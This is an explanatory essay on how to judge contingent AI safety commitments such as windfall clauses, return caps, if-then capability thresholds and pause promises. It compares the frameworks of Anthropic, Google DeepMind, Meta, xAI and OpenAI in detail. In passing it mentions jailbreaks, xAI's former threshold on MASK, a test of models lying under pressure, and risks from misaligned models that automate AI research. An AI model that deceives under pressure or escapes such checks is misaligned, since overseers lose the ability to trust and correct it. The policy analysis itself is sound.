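# How to judge AI safety commitments that bind only in extreme scenarios

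## What these commitments are and why they are hard to judge

AI safety commitments are public promises by AI companies to limit or offset the harm their systems might do. Many apply immediately, such as a promise to test each new model before release. Others require little of the company until some stated event happens, which may be years away or may never come. For example, a company might promise to give away part of its profits if they become enormous, or to stop training a model if it proves able to help an amateur build a biological weapon.

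A contingent commitment is a promise to make a sacrifice only if a stated event occurs. The event, or the measurement that stands in for it, is the trigger. These commitments are hardest to judge when the trigger is tied to a tail outcome, meaning an event that would have very large effects and is either improbable or far from present conditions. AI companies and the researchers around them have come up with four main kinds of contingent commitment.

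- A windfall clause is an advance promise by a company to give away a share of its profits above an extremely high level. O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), in *The Windfall Clause*, proposed it for profits that no firm could earn without breakthroughs in AI large enough to transform the economy.
- A return cap limits what investors may earn and sends everything above the limit to another owner, such as a nonprofit. When OpenAI (2019) set up a company that could take investors' money, it capped the first round's returns at 100 times the investment and assigned any excess to its nonprofit.
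- An if-then commitment is a promise that if a model has capability X, safeguards Y will be in place, with delay if they are not. In a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, Holden Karnofsky gives the example of a model that can walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, whose developer must then make sure that consumers have no easy way to get that help.
- A pause promise is a promise to stop training or deployment until required safeguards exist. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published one in 2023 as part of its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped it in February 2026.

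The two kinds overlap, since the delay at the end of an if-then commitment is a pause promise. Companies usually publish both in a safety framework, a policy on testing for severe risks and responding to them. The "capability X" in such a document is a capability threshold, a described level of model ability that triggers the commitment. Some frameworks also contain an exit clause, which lets the company waive or weaken its commitment, for example if a rival does not match it.

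Not all of these triggers are remote. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), several developers announced in 2025 that new models had set off early warnings, or said they could not rule out that further testing would show a model had crossed a threshold.

### Why companies prefer them to immediate limits

Unlike an immediate limit, which costs money at once, a contingent one costs money only if its trigger occurs, so its expected cost can be small even when the potential bill is huge. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a firm with a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year by 2060. If it did, it would owe about $488 billion a year under their formula. They estimate that the promise costs the firm only about $649 million today, after accounting for the long wait and the 99% chance of owing nothing.

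Companies have decent reasons to write a promise this way. A conditional limit avoids burdening systems that pose no serious danger, as a strict limit on every model would. It can also win support from people who disagree about when dangerous capabilities will arrive. According to the Carnegie Endowment primer, someone who expects them soon gets important safeguards soon, while someone who expects them late or never agrees to little more than regular testing. A conditional limit also helps a company plan. If its staff expect the capability in a certain number of years, they know when the safeguards have to work and which teams need more people.

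Commitments can be vague for honest reasons. Anthropic (2026) explains that it defined its early safety levels in detail but left the later ones largely undefined because it could not yet specify the right safeguards for models several generations away.

A company that does not intend to keep such a commitment can get the same benefits from making it. It gets credit now and may never have to act on the promise, and the more remote the trigger, the more attractive this is. Karnofsky (2026), who wrote *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* after joining Anthropic and leading the rewrite of its policy, expects that a company that made a promise only to look good will abandon it once it would clearly constrain the company. Until then, its published commitment could be word for word the same as a sincere company's.

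### A worked example

Suppose that half of the companies making some promise are sincere, and that a sincere company keeps it 90% of the time when the triggering scenario occurs. The other half, the symbolic companies, want credit for promising and keep the promise only 10% of the time. These numbers are invented, but the pattern they produce does not depend much on the exact values.

| | Sincere company | Symbolic company |
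|---|---|---|
| Share of all promisers | 50% | 50% |
| Chance of a trigger in any year | 5% | 5% |
| Chance of keeping the promise if triggered | 90% | 10% |
| Cost of keeping it | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| Expected cost per year | $450 million | $50 million |

The last row is the product of the three above it. For the sincere company, 5% of 90% of $10 billion is $450 million, and for the symbolic one, 5% of 10% of $10 billion is $50 million. The same announcement therefore has an expected cost one ninth as large for the symbolic company. If a reputation for responsibility is worth $100 million a year in easier hiring and friendlier regulators, the symbolic company comes out $50 million ahead by promising. The sincere one comes out $350 million behind, unless it also values the outcome for its own sake. This promise is less costly for dishonest companies, whereas a signal normally has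 to cost dishonest senders more to separate them from honest ones.

If several years pass without a trigger, an observer learns nothing about the company's sincerity, because each year had a 95% chance of being quiet whether the promise was sincere or symbolic. The probability that the company is sincere stays at 50%, even after ten quiet years in a row, which have about a 60% chance of happening. If the trigger then arrives and the company keeps its promise, that probability rises to 90%, because 45% of all companies facing a trigger are sincere and keep their promise, while 5% are symbolic and keep it anyway. If the company breaks its promise, the probability falls to 10%. An observer therefore learns nearly everything they can from the record in the year the trigger arrives, when the danger is already present.

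Real cases are messier, mostly in ways that make sincerity harder to judge. The jump to 90% requires a promise that was hard to keep. If the first test is easy, and symbolic companies pass it 80% of the time, a pass raises the probability of sincerity only to 53%. Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) models the general problem of people whose motives are uncertain and who can show they are reliable only through their actions. In some situations, they benefit from building a good reputation and then exploiting it.

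Years in which a company declares no trigger may also be evidence against its sincerity. If companies with symbolic commitments avoid admitting that a trigger has arrived, and so have a 1% chance of declaring one each year instead of 5%, ten years without a declaration should lower the probability that a company is sincere to about 40%.

The example also assumes that the promise still exists when the trigger comes. *OpenAI completed restructuring, freeing it to go public* describes how OpenAI's limit of 100 times the investment disappeared in a later restructuring, and Anthropic chose to restructure its policy "before we reach these higher levels". A company that withdraws a promise before the trigger has neither kept nor broken it, and may not be acting cynically. Karnofsky argues that AI changes so fast that a rigid promise can leave a company bound to something that no longer helps safety.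 But outsiders who were waiting for the trigger to see whether the company would keep its promise never find out.

### Credible promises, cheap talk and costly signals

Much of the useful vocabulary for this problem comes from economists and scholars of international relations, who have worked on it for decades. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) defines a credible commitment between states as one that adversaries believe the promiser will uphold. Game theorists also require that keeping the promise be the rational choice when it falls due. For companies, a workable definition is that a promise is credible if outsiders have good reason to expect the company to keep it. A symbolic promise earns the company credit now, but the company would probably not keep it. Sincerity does not guarantee credibility, because a company that intends to keep its promise can still face time inconsistency,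 which means that the promise is worth making now but not worth keeping when it falls due.

Farrell (1987), in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, defines cheap talk as communication that is "costless, nonbinding, nonverifiable". A blog post that says a company takes catastrophic risk seriously is close to a pure case. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, reject both the view that such statements should be dismissed altogether and the view that talk generally leads to good outcomes. Farrell's own model suggests that conflicts of interest limit what talk can achieve. Firms deciding whether to enter a market can use talk to coordinate in part, but even a small conflict of interest stops them from coordinating completely. A company's statement that it does not want its model to help terrorists is believable on its face, since it has no reason to want the opposite. A statement that it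 will give up a year's lead over its rivals is harder to believe, since it has a reason to keep that lead.

A costly signal is a statement or action that exposes the sender to a loss. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, says leaders can tie their hands, arranging to suffer later if they fail to follow through, typically because an audience at home will punish them, or sink costs, taking the loss up front, for instance by mobilising troops. A 2023 brief from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applies the idea to AI and adds instalment costs, which the sender bears in the future, and reducible costs, which it bears at once but can partly recover depending on what it does next. The brief classifies public commitments to test and evaluate models as tying hands, which is right only if someone would punish a company for going back on them.

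Extreme scenarios weaken all of these signals. Patell and Guest consider a country that may gain overwhelming power from AI and wants its rivals to believe that it would not use that power to destroy them. An aggressive government has at least as much reason as a restrained one to make reassuring gestures, even burdensome ones, because they give it time to become too strong to resist. Penalties that look heavy today may look trivial to whoever holds that power, and the people in charge by then may want different things from the people who made the promise.

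The argument concerns governments and applies only loosely to companies. A company that breaks its word may still face courts, regulators, and staff who can resign, and it seems unlikely to become too powerful for all of them to constrain. The point about timing still applies, because an insincere promiser can behave well for as long as that requires little sacrifice, and a contingent commitment requires little until it is triggered.

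### Whether the promise changes anything

A promise may not change what a company does, even if the company is certain to keep it. "Real constraint" is the difference between what the company does and what it would have done without the promise.

The idea comes from the study of treaties. *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) responds to scholars who had found that states mostly comply with their agreements without much enforcement. It describes a school board member who compares orchestras in two districts, one of which has cut rehearsals by 75%. She counts few mistakes in either and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money, overlooking the possibility that the orchestra that rehearses less switched to easier pieces. States may likewise prefer agreements they can easily keep, so a high rate of compliance may show only that the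 agreements require little. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom therefore measure a treaty's depth by how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it.

The more a promise requires someone to change what they would otherwise do, the harder it is to sustain. In an example where two countries start with tariffs of 100%, the threat of two rounds of retaliation is enough to sustain a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5%, but even the threat of endless retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

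The same test applies to an AI company. Suppose the sincere company in the worked example would have spent its $10 billion in 85 out of 100 triggers anyway, because its leaders were frightened of the model. If the promise raises that to 90, it constrains the company in only five of the 100 cases, despite the company's sincerity. A company could also sincerely promise to pause at a capability that it never comes near. These effects are hard to measure because nobody observes what the company would have done without the promise. Downs and colleagues suggest estimating this from the company's position on the day of signing, or from the trend before it, and admit that either method is crude. Both are less reliable still when a company's plans are mostly secret.

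A commitment can also constrain a company before the trigger is reached, because a company that may need a safeguard has to start building it early. Anthropic describes its policy as "an internal forcing function". The policy required strong defences against jailbreaks (patterns of prompting that get a model to break its own rules) once models might help people make chemical or biological weapons. The company built classifiers that screen the model's inputs and outputs, and activated the full set of safeguards in May 2025. Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have reached this level of protection without something very much like the policy. The work depended on many departments with other priorities, and a public goal gave them a reason to cooperate.

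He helped to invent the policy, so his judgement deserves some discount. But he also admits that he is unsure whether the defences were worth all the effort, and that the far harder requirements at the next levels produced no such urgency. Those requirements instead created pressure to declare that models lacked the relevant capabilities, so a promise can push a company in the wrong direction even before its conditions are met. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* lists this incentive among the company's reasons for the rewrite.

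Some of the angriest disagreement over these policies comes from people considering different periods. On the forum LessWrong, commenters on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* object that a company has not committed to pausing if it can change the commitment whenever it likes. Karnofsky replies that the policies never needed to be ironclad, since the prospect of embarrassment was enough to get safeguards built. Both can be right, because a promise may lead a company to build safeguards for years and still be broken when its trigger is reached. The critics are asking what happens at the trigger, while Karnofsky is mostly describing the years before it.

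Since the record will usually be silent, the judgement has to come from the promise itself and from the position of the company that made it. The steps go in this order, because each depends on the ones before:

1. Restate the promise as a rule that an outsider could check.
2. Test whether anyone could see the trigger arrive, and whether the company would declare it.
3. Work out whether the company would still want to keep the promise when it falls due.
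4. Find out who can change, waive or enforce it.
5. Weigh the indirect evidence that is available before the trigger, such as money already spent and smaller promises already tested.

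## Restating the promise as a rule that can be checked

A safety framework can run to thirty pages or more, with the condition in one section, the duty in another and the exception in a footnote. The first step is to gather these pieces into one rule with six parts:

1. Trigger: what event or measurement makes the promise fall due?
2. Measurer: who decides whether it has happened?
3. Required action: what must the company then do, or stop doing?
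4. Deadline: by when?
5. Exits: what lets the company waive or weaken the duty?
6. Consequence of breach: what happens if the company does not comply?

The answers should come from the company's own text. If the text has no answer, the correct entry is "none stated". Each such gap is a finding because it leaves the company a specific freedom. If the company sets no deadline, no delay can break the commitment, and if it doesn't say who does the measuring, outsiders don't know whose decision to ask about.

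Suppose a company announces that it will pause if its models become too dangerous. The announcement includes a trigger and an action, but an outsider could use neither, because the company has not said how dangerous is too dangerous or whether it would pause training, release or both. The other four parts are missing, so nobody could show that the company had broken its promise.

### Karnofsky's template

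Karnofsky's Carnegie Endowment primer illustrates his template for if-then commitments with one example, in enough detail to fill most of the six parts. The trigger is a model that can advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance, for instance more than 10%, of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. Karnofsky describes this person as having a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise.

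The developer may therefore deploy the model only if a determined user would reliably fail to get the advice. It may store the model only if terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), since anyone who has them can remove the safeguards. A developer that cannot meet both conditions should neither deploy nor store such a model. In practice, this means pausing early, when tests show that the capability is close.

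Karnofsky is less specific about the other parts. He does not define how much damage counts as catastrophic or say who would do the measuring, though he hopes qualified outside auditors will emerge. He accepts that early voluntary commitments may need an exit clause for when a developer outside the system is about to build something more capable. He states no penalty and looks to regulation to provide one eventually.

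So the template is also incomplete as a rule. That fits his two purposes for it, which are to try out a scheme that regulators could later adopt and to help developers plan. He describes the work as "experimenting and prototyping", and does not expect voluntary commitments to stop companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities.

Painter (2025) describes the second purpose in *Challenges in Creating "If-Then Commitments" for Extreme Security*. He is policy director at METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous capabilities and advises companies on these policies. He argues that a written link between capabilities and safeguards shows a company's leaders that a missing safeguard could someday delay the next model, so they hire accordingly. Without that link, they can regard the safety and security teams as nice to have but unrelated to the product. Painter helps write these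 policies, and he offers no figures to support his impression.

A commitment can have that effect inside a company even if half of its six parts are missing, but outsiders need all six to rely on it.

### How the wording changes the duty

The value of each part of the promise depends heavily on its verbs. A good test is to ask what the company would have to do to break each sentence. The examples below come from three current frameworks: version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 2 of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, and the framework that xAI (2026), which develops the Grok models, put into effect in June.

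| Verb | Example | What would break the promise |
|---|---|---|
| Will | Meta will publish a preparedness report for each open or closed release of a frontier model | Releasing a model and publishing no report |
| Aim to | Google DeepMind aims to inform governments if a model poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety | Not trying, which outsiders could rarely prove |
| Recommend | Google DeepMind recommends very strong security for models that could do the work of any of its AI research teams | Nothing |
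| May | xAI may temporarily shut down a system if running it would unjustifiably increase a risk | Nothing |

Only the first row describes a breach that an outsider could see. But even a promise that says "will" can still leave the decision to the company. xAI writes that it will proceed with a model only if the risks "are determined to be acceptable". It does not say who determines this or what level of risk is acceptable. xAI would break the promise only if it concluded that a risk was unacceptable and went ahead anyway.

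The verb attached to the safeguards matters as much. A company can keep a promise to specify safeguards by writing a document, but a promise to have them in place requires it to build them. Meta requires safeguards to be "defined, implemented and validated" before it deploys a model above its High threshold, so someone must also have tested them. Google DeepMind may wait until a model reaches the threshold to choose specific safeguards, on the grounds that people cannot always anticipate what will suit models beyond the current frontier.

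That is a fair reason, and soft wording often has one. Google DeepMind also openly says that it recommends rather than requires its strongest security level because it believes the measure would do little good unless the whole industry adopted it. A reader can accept this explanation and still record that the passage does not require anyone to do anything.

### Two biological thresholds, part by part

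Both Google DeepMind and Meta have a threshold for models that could help people make biological weapons. Restated in six parts, they look like this:

| Part | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The model helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" | Deployment could "substantially contribute" to a listed scenario, such as a small, low-skilled group mastering complex biological work |
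| Measurer | Company staff, with outside experts "as needed"; an unnamed "appropriate governance function" accepts the remaining risk | The Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk |
| Required action | Bring the risk from release down to an acceptable level; protect the weights to a recommended standard | Bring the risk down to "moderate or lower" with validated safeguards; tighten access to the weights |
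| Deadline | Before external release; for security, before further development as well | Before deployment |
| Exits | The company may judge weaker security adequate, or decide that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks | None listed, but the company judges which safeguards are "sufficient" and may change its tests |
| Consequence of breach | None stated | None stated |

Google DeepMind's trigger is stricter than it first appears because, according to a footnote, the company measures the extra help against a world without generative AI. A model can therefore reach the threshold even if a rival's model already gives the same help. But when the company later decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it may consider what other public models can do. If a similar model with few safeguards is already available, the company counts its own release as adding little risk.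 Outsiders will find the trigger hard to apply because the framework does not specify the scenarios used for the comparison or quantify "severe".

The security duty has a similar exception. The recommended standard for this threshold, called Security Level 2+, includes protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. But the company can proceed without meeting it if it "otherwise" judges its security adequate, for instance because it matches what others apply to comparable models. The company must therefore meet the standard unless it judges that less security is adequate.

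An exit clause can be narrower than this. As Painter describes it, the clause METR originally proposed would let a developer continue past its own red line if it believed that the world already faced intolerable risk and that stopping would make things worse. The developer would then have to notify the authorities, argue for state intervention, and tell its staff and the public that the danger was now real. An outsider could check whether it had done those things.

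Comparing versions of a policy can also reveal a missing part. According to the Carnegie Endowment primer, Google DeepMind wrote in 2024 that if a model reached a threshold before the safeguards were ready, it would "put on hold further deployment or development" or adopt additional protocols. Version 3.1 has no such sentence, though it still requires internal approval before release, which serves part of the same purpose. For biological and other misuse risks, the only condition on further development is the security standard with its exit. The current version is firmer in another respect, because it pairs each of its main thresholds with a security level, which the 2024 version did not.

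The promise, then, is roughly that some internal body at Google DeepMind will decide that the remaining risk is acceptable before the company releases a model that gives modestly equipped attackers serious help with such a weapon. To check this, an outsider would need to know which body decided, when, and on what evidence. An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, rates the update as an improvement overall but finds the new governance section thin, with limited external accountability.

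Meta's version is easier to check because it names the two officers who assign the risk level and gives numbers for some of its tests. One is BioTIER, which tests whether a model refuses requests for information that could help someone develop biological weapons. In Meta's example of its release criteria, a model must refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time, and at least 40% of the time under typical attempts to get around the safeguards. A model could meet this criterion while answering up to 60% of the test requests unsafely in the second case. Many readers will find that lax, and they can object to it only because Meta published the figure.

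Meta's cybersecurity rule is even better because it sets a numerical threshold for when the duty begins and delays release while tests are unfinished. If a model solves at least 75% of any category of simple hacking challenges, given ten attempts at each, Meta provisionally rates it High and doesn't deploy it until the company has finished harder tests.

The wording gets weaker at Meta's top threshold, Critical, which covers models that could be dangerous even during development. Meta's summary table allows development to continue if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels", but its explanation a page later requires safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate or lower. When a text contains two versions of a duty, the restatement should record both and assume the company could rely on the weaker one. Meta also limits its protection of the weights at this level to what is technically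 feasible and "commercially practicable", a limit it does not set at the less dangerous High level.

In April 2026 Meta applied the framework to a new model. The *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026) concludes that the safeguards "reduce catastrophic risks to acceptable levels" for release in the company's AI app. Publishing the report lets outsiders examine the reasoning, but Meta still filled the measurer's role. The company wrote the rule, assessed the model and accepted the remaining risk.

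### A threshold that lost its numbers

xAI's framework went in the opposite direction. In the version of December 2025, xAI (2025) set two numerical conditions for deploying a model. It had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and it had to be dishonest less than half of the time on MASK, a test that compares a model's answers under pressure to lie with its answers to neutral questions. The June 2026 version has neither figure. xAI mentions thresholds, risk tiers and safety margins there, but gives no values for them.

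The newer rule states three of the six parts: a trigger (an unacceptable risk), an action (do not proceed) and a deadline (before proceeding). It doesn't say who measures the risk or what happens if xAI breaks the rule. It also lists no exits, but xAI has little need for them because it can decide case by case what is acceptable. The rule is broader than many others, since it covers development and use as well as release, but it would be very hard to tell whether xAI had broken it.

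The old numbers were not demanding. A model that lied in 49% of the MASK cases would have passed, so the condition may have constrained xAI very little. But MASK is a public benchmark, so an outsider could have run it and announced that a model had failed. The questions about biology and chemistry came from an internal benchmark, so that figure was precise, but outsiders could not have checked it in the same way.

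### How researchers have graded the texts

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes grading frameworks from A to F on seven criteria, broken down into 21 indicators. It includes only a sample grading. The most detailed recent comparison is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), from the nonprofit SaferAI. It scores 12 companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Two researchers scored the frameworks first, and two others reviewed the scores. Firm commitments ("we will") earned higher scores than tentative ones ("we may consider").

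Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. G42, an Emirati company, scored 24%, Meta 21%, Google DeepMind 20%, Microsoft and Amazon 18% each, xAI and NVIDIA 16% each, Magic 11%, Naver 10% and Cohere 8%. The median was 18%. These scores look low partly because the standard comes from industries with decades of practice. It may be fairer to compare them with 54%, the score a framework would get if it combined the companies' best existing provision on every criterion.

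The most relevant criterion here is whether a company has a clear policy to stop if it cannot meet its own safeguards. The highest score was 50%, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI received, and most of the other eight companies got 25% or less. Meta and xAI received the same score even though Stelling and colleagues describe Meta's promise to stop development as clear and xAI's as heavily hedged. The quoted passage is therefore more useful than the score to someone deciding whether to rely on a particular promise.

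Some of the scores are also out of date, because they apply to Anthropic's policy of May 2025, which it has since replaced, and to earlier versions of the Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI frameworks. G42's third-place score calls for caution because SaferAI helped to write its framework, as the researchers disclose.

In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) classified key passages of OpenAI's April 2025 framework by how strongly each one directs the chief executive, the internal safety advisory group or the board's safety committee to act. From weakest to strongest, a passage could allow an action, encourage it, request it or demand it. They found requests to evaluate models for a few dangers, including biological weapons and cyberattacks, but no demands. The chief executive can reject the advisory group's recommendations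 or decide without the group. The researchers conclude that the framework guarantees no safeguards.

That conclusion follows partly from the method. One of their reasons for finding no demands is that the framework is "nothing more than a PDF file", which is true of every voluntary policy, however strict. Their claim that OpenAI encourages the release of models with "Medium" dangerous capabilities is also overstated. OpenAI dropped the "low" and "medium" labels because they had played no practical role, which sounds more like allowing such releases than encouraging them. The finding about the chief executive is stronger because it is based on OpenAI's own words.

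The classification can also hide differences between exits. Coggins and colleagues stress that OpenAI may lower its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system. The passage they quote requires OpenAI to confirm the facts rigorously, judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce it publicly, and remain more protective than the other developer. An outsider could at least check the announcement. Google DeepMind's security exit has no such requirement.

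Even careful grading measures only the document. Stelling and colleagues scored Meta slightly above Google DeepMind, while AI Lab Watch, an earlier scorecard that also counted evidence such as safety research, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Grades will be too low for a company with strong internal practices and a short policy, and too high for one that ignores its detailed policy. They also don't measure whether a threshold is in the right place, so a company could earn full marks for a precise threshold set too high to catch a dangerous model.

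If the document sets no consequence for breaking the promise, an outside source such as a law may set one. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains unclear. Such a law also gives companies a reason to write less specific commitments, which are harder to violate.

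xAI's record shows how far text and conduct can diverge. Stelling and colleagues report that it released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without a model card, the usual summary of a model's tests and risks, despite a commitment to share evaluation results. Its draft framework had contained specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4's results on cybersecurity tests exceeded them. When xAI published the final framework that August, the thresholds were gone.

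## Testing whether the trigger can be seen and will be declared

A clearly written trigger can still fail in three ways. It may be impossible to measure whether the trigger has been reached. The company that does the measuring may lose money by announcing that it has. Or the company may redefine the trigger as its models come close, much as xAI's cybersecurity thresholds disappeared after Grok 4 had exceeded them. Unclear tests make the last two problems worse, because they make it easier for a company to avoid declaring a trigger and give it a respectable reason to rewrite one.

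Profit is a comparatively easy trigger to observe because companies keep audited accounts. There are no equivalent accounts of a model's ability to help someone build a weapon.

### When tests cannot settle the question

Anthropic originally hoped that its capability thresholds would persuade the whole industry to act. When a model crossed one, the company would add its own safeguards and show its evidence to governments and other developers. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that the thresholds were "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". It described its results in biology as a "zone of ambiguity".

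As long as its models failed the tests that are quick and easy to run, Anthropic could argue that the risk was low. Its models now pass most of these tests, so it can no longer make that argument. But passing doesn't show that the risk is high, because answering questions about biology is much easier than guiding an amateur through months of practical work. The company therefore supported an extensive wet-lab trial, a study of work in a real laboratory. The results were still ambiguous, especially because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

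A slow trial is better for detecting danger than for ruling it out. Suppose a trial takes nine months and the company releases a better model every three months. If the tested model gave amateurs dangerous help, later models probably would too, so the result still matters. If it gave them no useful help, that is weak evidence that a model three releases later would also give none.

Anthropic added the relevant safeguards anyway, as a precaution, but its doubts left it with "a weak external case" for asking other companies to do the same.

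The company gives this account as one of its reasons for changing its policy, so it has an interest in the conclusion. Other evidence supports this account, at least for AI research. The METR report *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) finds that the relevant abilities are getting harder to measure. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary, notes that the company's best task-based tests in this area have saturated, meaning models score too high for the tests to distinguish between them.

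### Who has to prove what

Inconclusive tests weaken a promise less if it specifies what the company must do while it is uncertain. Suppose the tests leave a 30% chance that a model has crossed a threshold. A company that promised to act when a model has crossed has no duty yet, because this one probably hasn't, but a company that promised to act unless it can rule out a crossing must act now.

The table assumes that the company accepts that a crossing has happened once it is 90% sure, and rules one out when the chance is below 5%.

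| Chance that the model has crossed | "Act if crossed" | "Act unless crossing is ruled out" |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | No duty | No duty |
| 30% | No duty | Must act |
| 70% | No duty | Must act |
| 95% | Must act | Must act |

If ten models each have a 30% chance of having crossed the threshold, about three will have crossed it. "Act if crossed" leaves all three without safeguards, while "act unless crossing is ruled out" also requires safeguards for the seven harmless models. If safeguards cost $1 billion per model and work perfectly, the cautious rule costs $10 billion and pays for itself if each dangerous model would otherwise cause at least $3.3 billion in expected harm, equivalent to a one-in-30 chance of a $100 billion catastrophe. If the required action is instead a long pause that costs $50 billion per model, the expected harm has to be about $167 billion, equivalent to a one-in-six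 chance of a trillion-dollar catastrophe. A company can therefore accept the cautious rule when it requires cheap safeguards but try to avoid it when it requires a pause.

The rule also affects a company's incentive to test its models well. A company that must act only on proof of danger benefits from weak tests, because they won't produce that proof. If it must instead act until it can show that a model is safe, weak tests cost it money and better ones may save it some.

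Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required the company to show that a model was far enough below each threshold. If it could not, it would "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold". Anthropic's decision to add the biology safeguards without proof that they were needed is consistent with this rule. OpenAI faced the same issue in 2026, when it found that it could not rule out a dangerous capability in its Astra model (covered in a later section).

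Even the cautious rule, "act unless crossing is ruled out", depends on who judges the evidence. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable model, automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the company had not adequately supported this claim. This criticism of the evidence doesn't mean that the risk was high, but if the rule had applied with an outside judge, inadequate evidence would have been enough to trigger the commitment. Because Anthropic was judging its own case, the review did not oblige it to act.

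### Who gains from declaring

In most safety frameworks, the company that measures whether the trigger has been reached also bears the consequences if it has. When a result can be interpreted in several ways, even honest staff under commercial pressure can settle on the interpretation that lets them release the model.

A clause in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft created the opposite incentive. Under their partnership, which began in 2019, Microsoft supplied costly computing power and received extensive rights over OpenAI's work. Those rights excluded artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly meaning AI that can do most valuable work better than people. OpenAI's board was to decide when the company had reached AGI. By declaring it, the board could have cut Microsoft off from OpenAI's most valuable technology, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to declare early.

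The two companies changed these terms in October 2025. Fortune reported that they agreed to have an independent expert panel verify AGI and reduced the consequences of its verdict. Microsoft kept access to OpenAI's technology until 2032, including any models the panel verified as AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first. If the panel verified AGI in 2028, Microsoft would lose its research rights two years early but keep its access to the models.

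A neutral judge and lower stakes both make it less tempting to manipulate a trigger, but they don't make AGI easier to measure, and the panel would still have to decide what counts as AGI. Microsoft had billions of dollars at stake and could bargain over who would make the decision, which may explain why this contract got a panel when most capability thresholds have none. The people a safety threshold is meant to protect are not parties to any contract, so a company can appoint itself judge without asking them.

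### Anthropic's changing threshold for automated research

Anthropic has a threshold for AI that can automate or greatly speed up AI research, because such a model could help build its successor and set off a feedback loop. Other dangerous abilities might then arrive faster than anyone could prepare for them. The company has redefined this threshold several times as its models have improved.

Anthropic had already loosened its triggers. According to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), it downgraded an earlier threshold for autonomous replication in October 2024, so that reaching it would lead to more testing and faster preparation but no longer to stricter safeguards. Anthropic also stopped specifying its tests in advance and dropped a sixfold safety buffer, on the grounds that the science was too immature to determine how large a buffer should be.

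| Policy | Trigger | What the company must or plans to do |
|---|---|---|
| Version 2.2, May 2025: AI R&D-4 | A model can fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic | Protect the weights against non-state attackers; make an "affirmative case" that it has reduced the risks from misaligned models to acceptable levels |
| Version 2.2, May 2025: AI R&D-5 | A model can dramatically accelerate "effective scaling" | At minimum, protect the weights against state-level attackers; probably make an affirmative case |
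| Version 3.0, February 2026 | A model could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one | Pursue ambitious security research, log and analyse critical AI development, assess alignment, publish Risk Reports |
| Version 3.4, July 2026 | Models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost; or the company observes or expects a doubled pace of progress, plausibly due to automation and likely to accelerate further | The same plans |

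GovAI points out that the February 2026 trigger matches Anthropic's earlier interpretation of AI R&D-5. So Anthropic kept the higher of its two old thresholds and dropped the lower one, along with the commitment to make an affirmative case for safety. The "strong argument" for safety that replaced the affirmative case is only a recommendation for the industry, though Risk Reports may contain some of the same analysis.

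The new definition can reasonably be called a correction. The danger comes from faster progress, and a company could automate every junior researcher without speeding up progress much, or speed it up without fully automating any single job. A junior researcher's work also changes as soon as AI takes over part of it, so the old threshold could have caused lasting disputes about what the job was. The July wording covers both full replacement of the research staff and dramatic acceleration, and both conditions closely resemble a trigger Karnofsky proposed in 2024, before he led the rewrite at Anthropic. The company also published its reasons for each change and admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

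It can be called a retreat because Anthropic gave up the junior-researcher threshold, which was the nearer of the two and would probably have been reached first. That threshold would have required a reasoned case that the company had made the risks acceptable. Anthropic also reversed the burden of proof. The 2025 policy required it to act if it could not show that a model was safely below the threshold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) applies the threshold once "we determine" that a model has the capability, and version 3.4 keeps that wording. A 30% chance that a model had crossed the threshold would therefore have required action under the old policy but does not under the new one. The July version is more cautious in two respects, since it counts an expected doubling and requires only that automation be a plausible cause of it.

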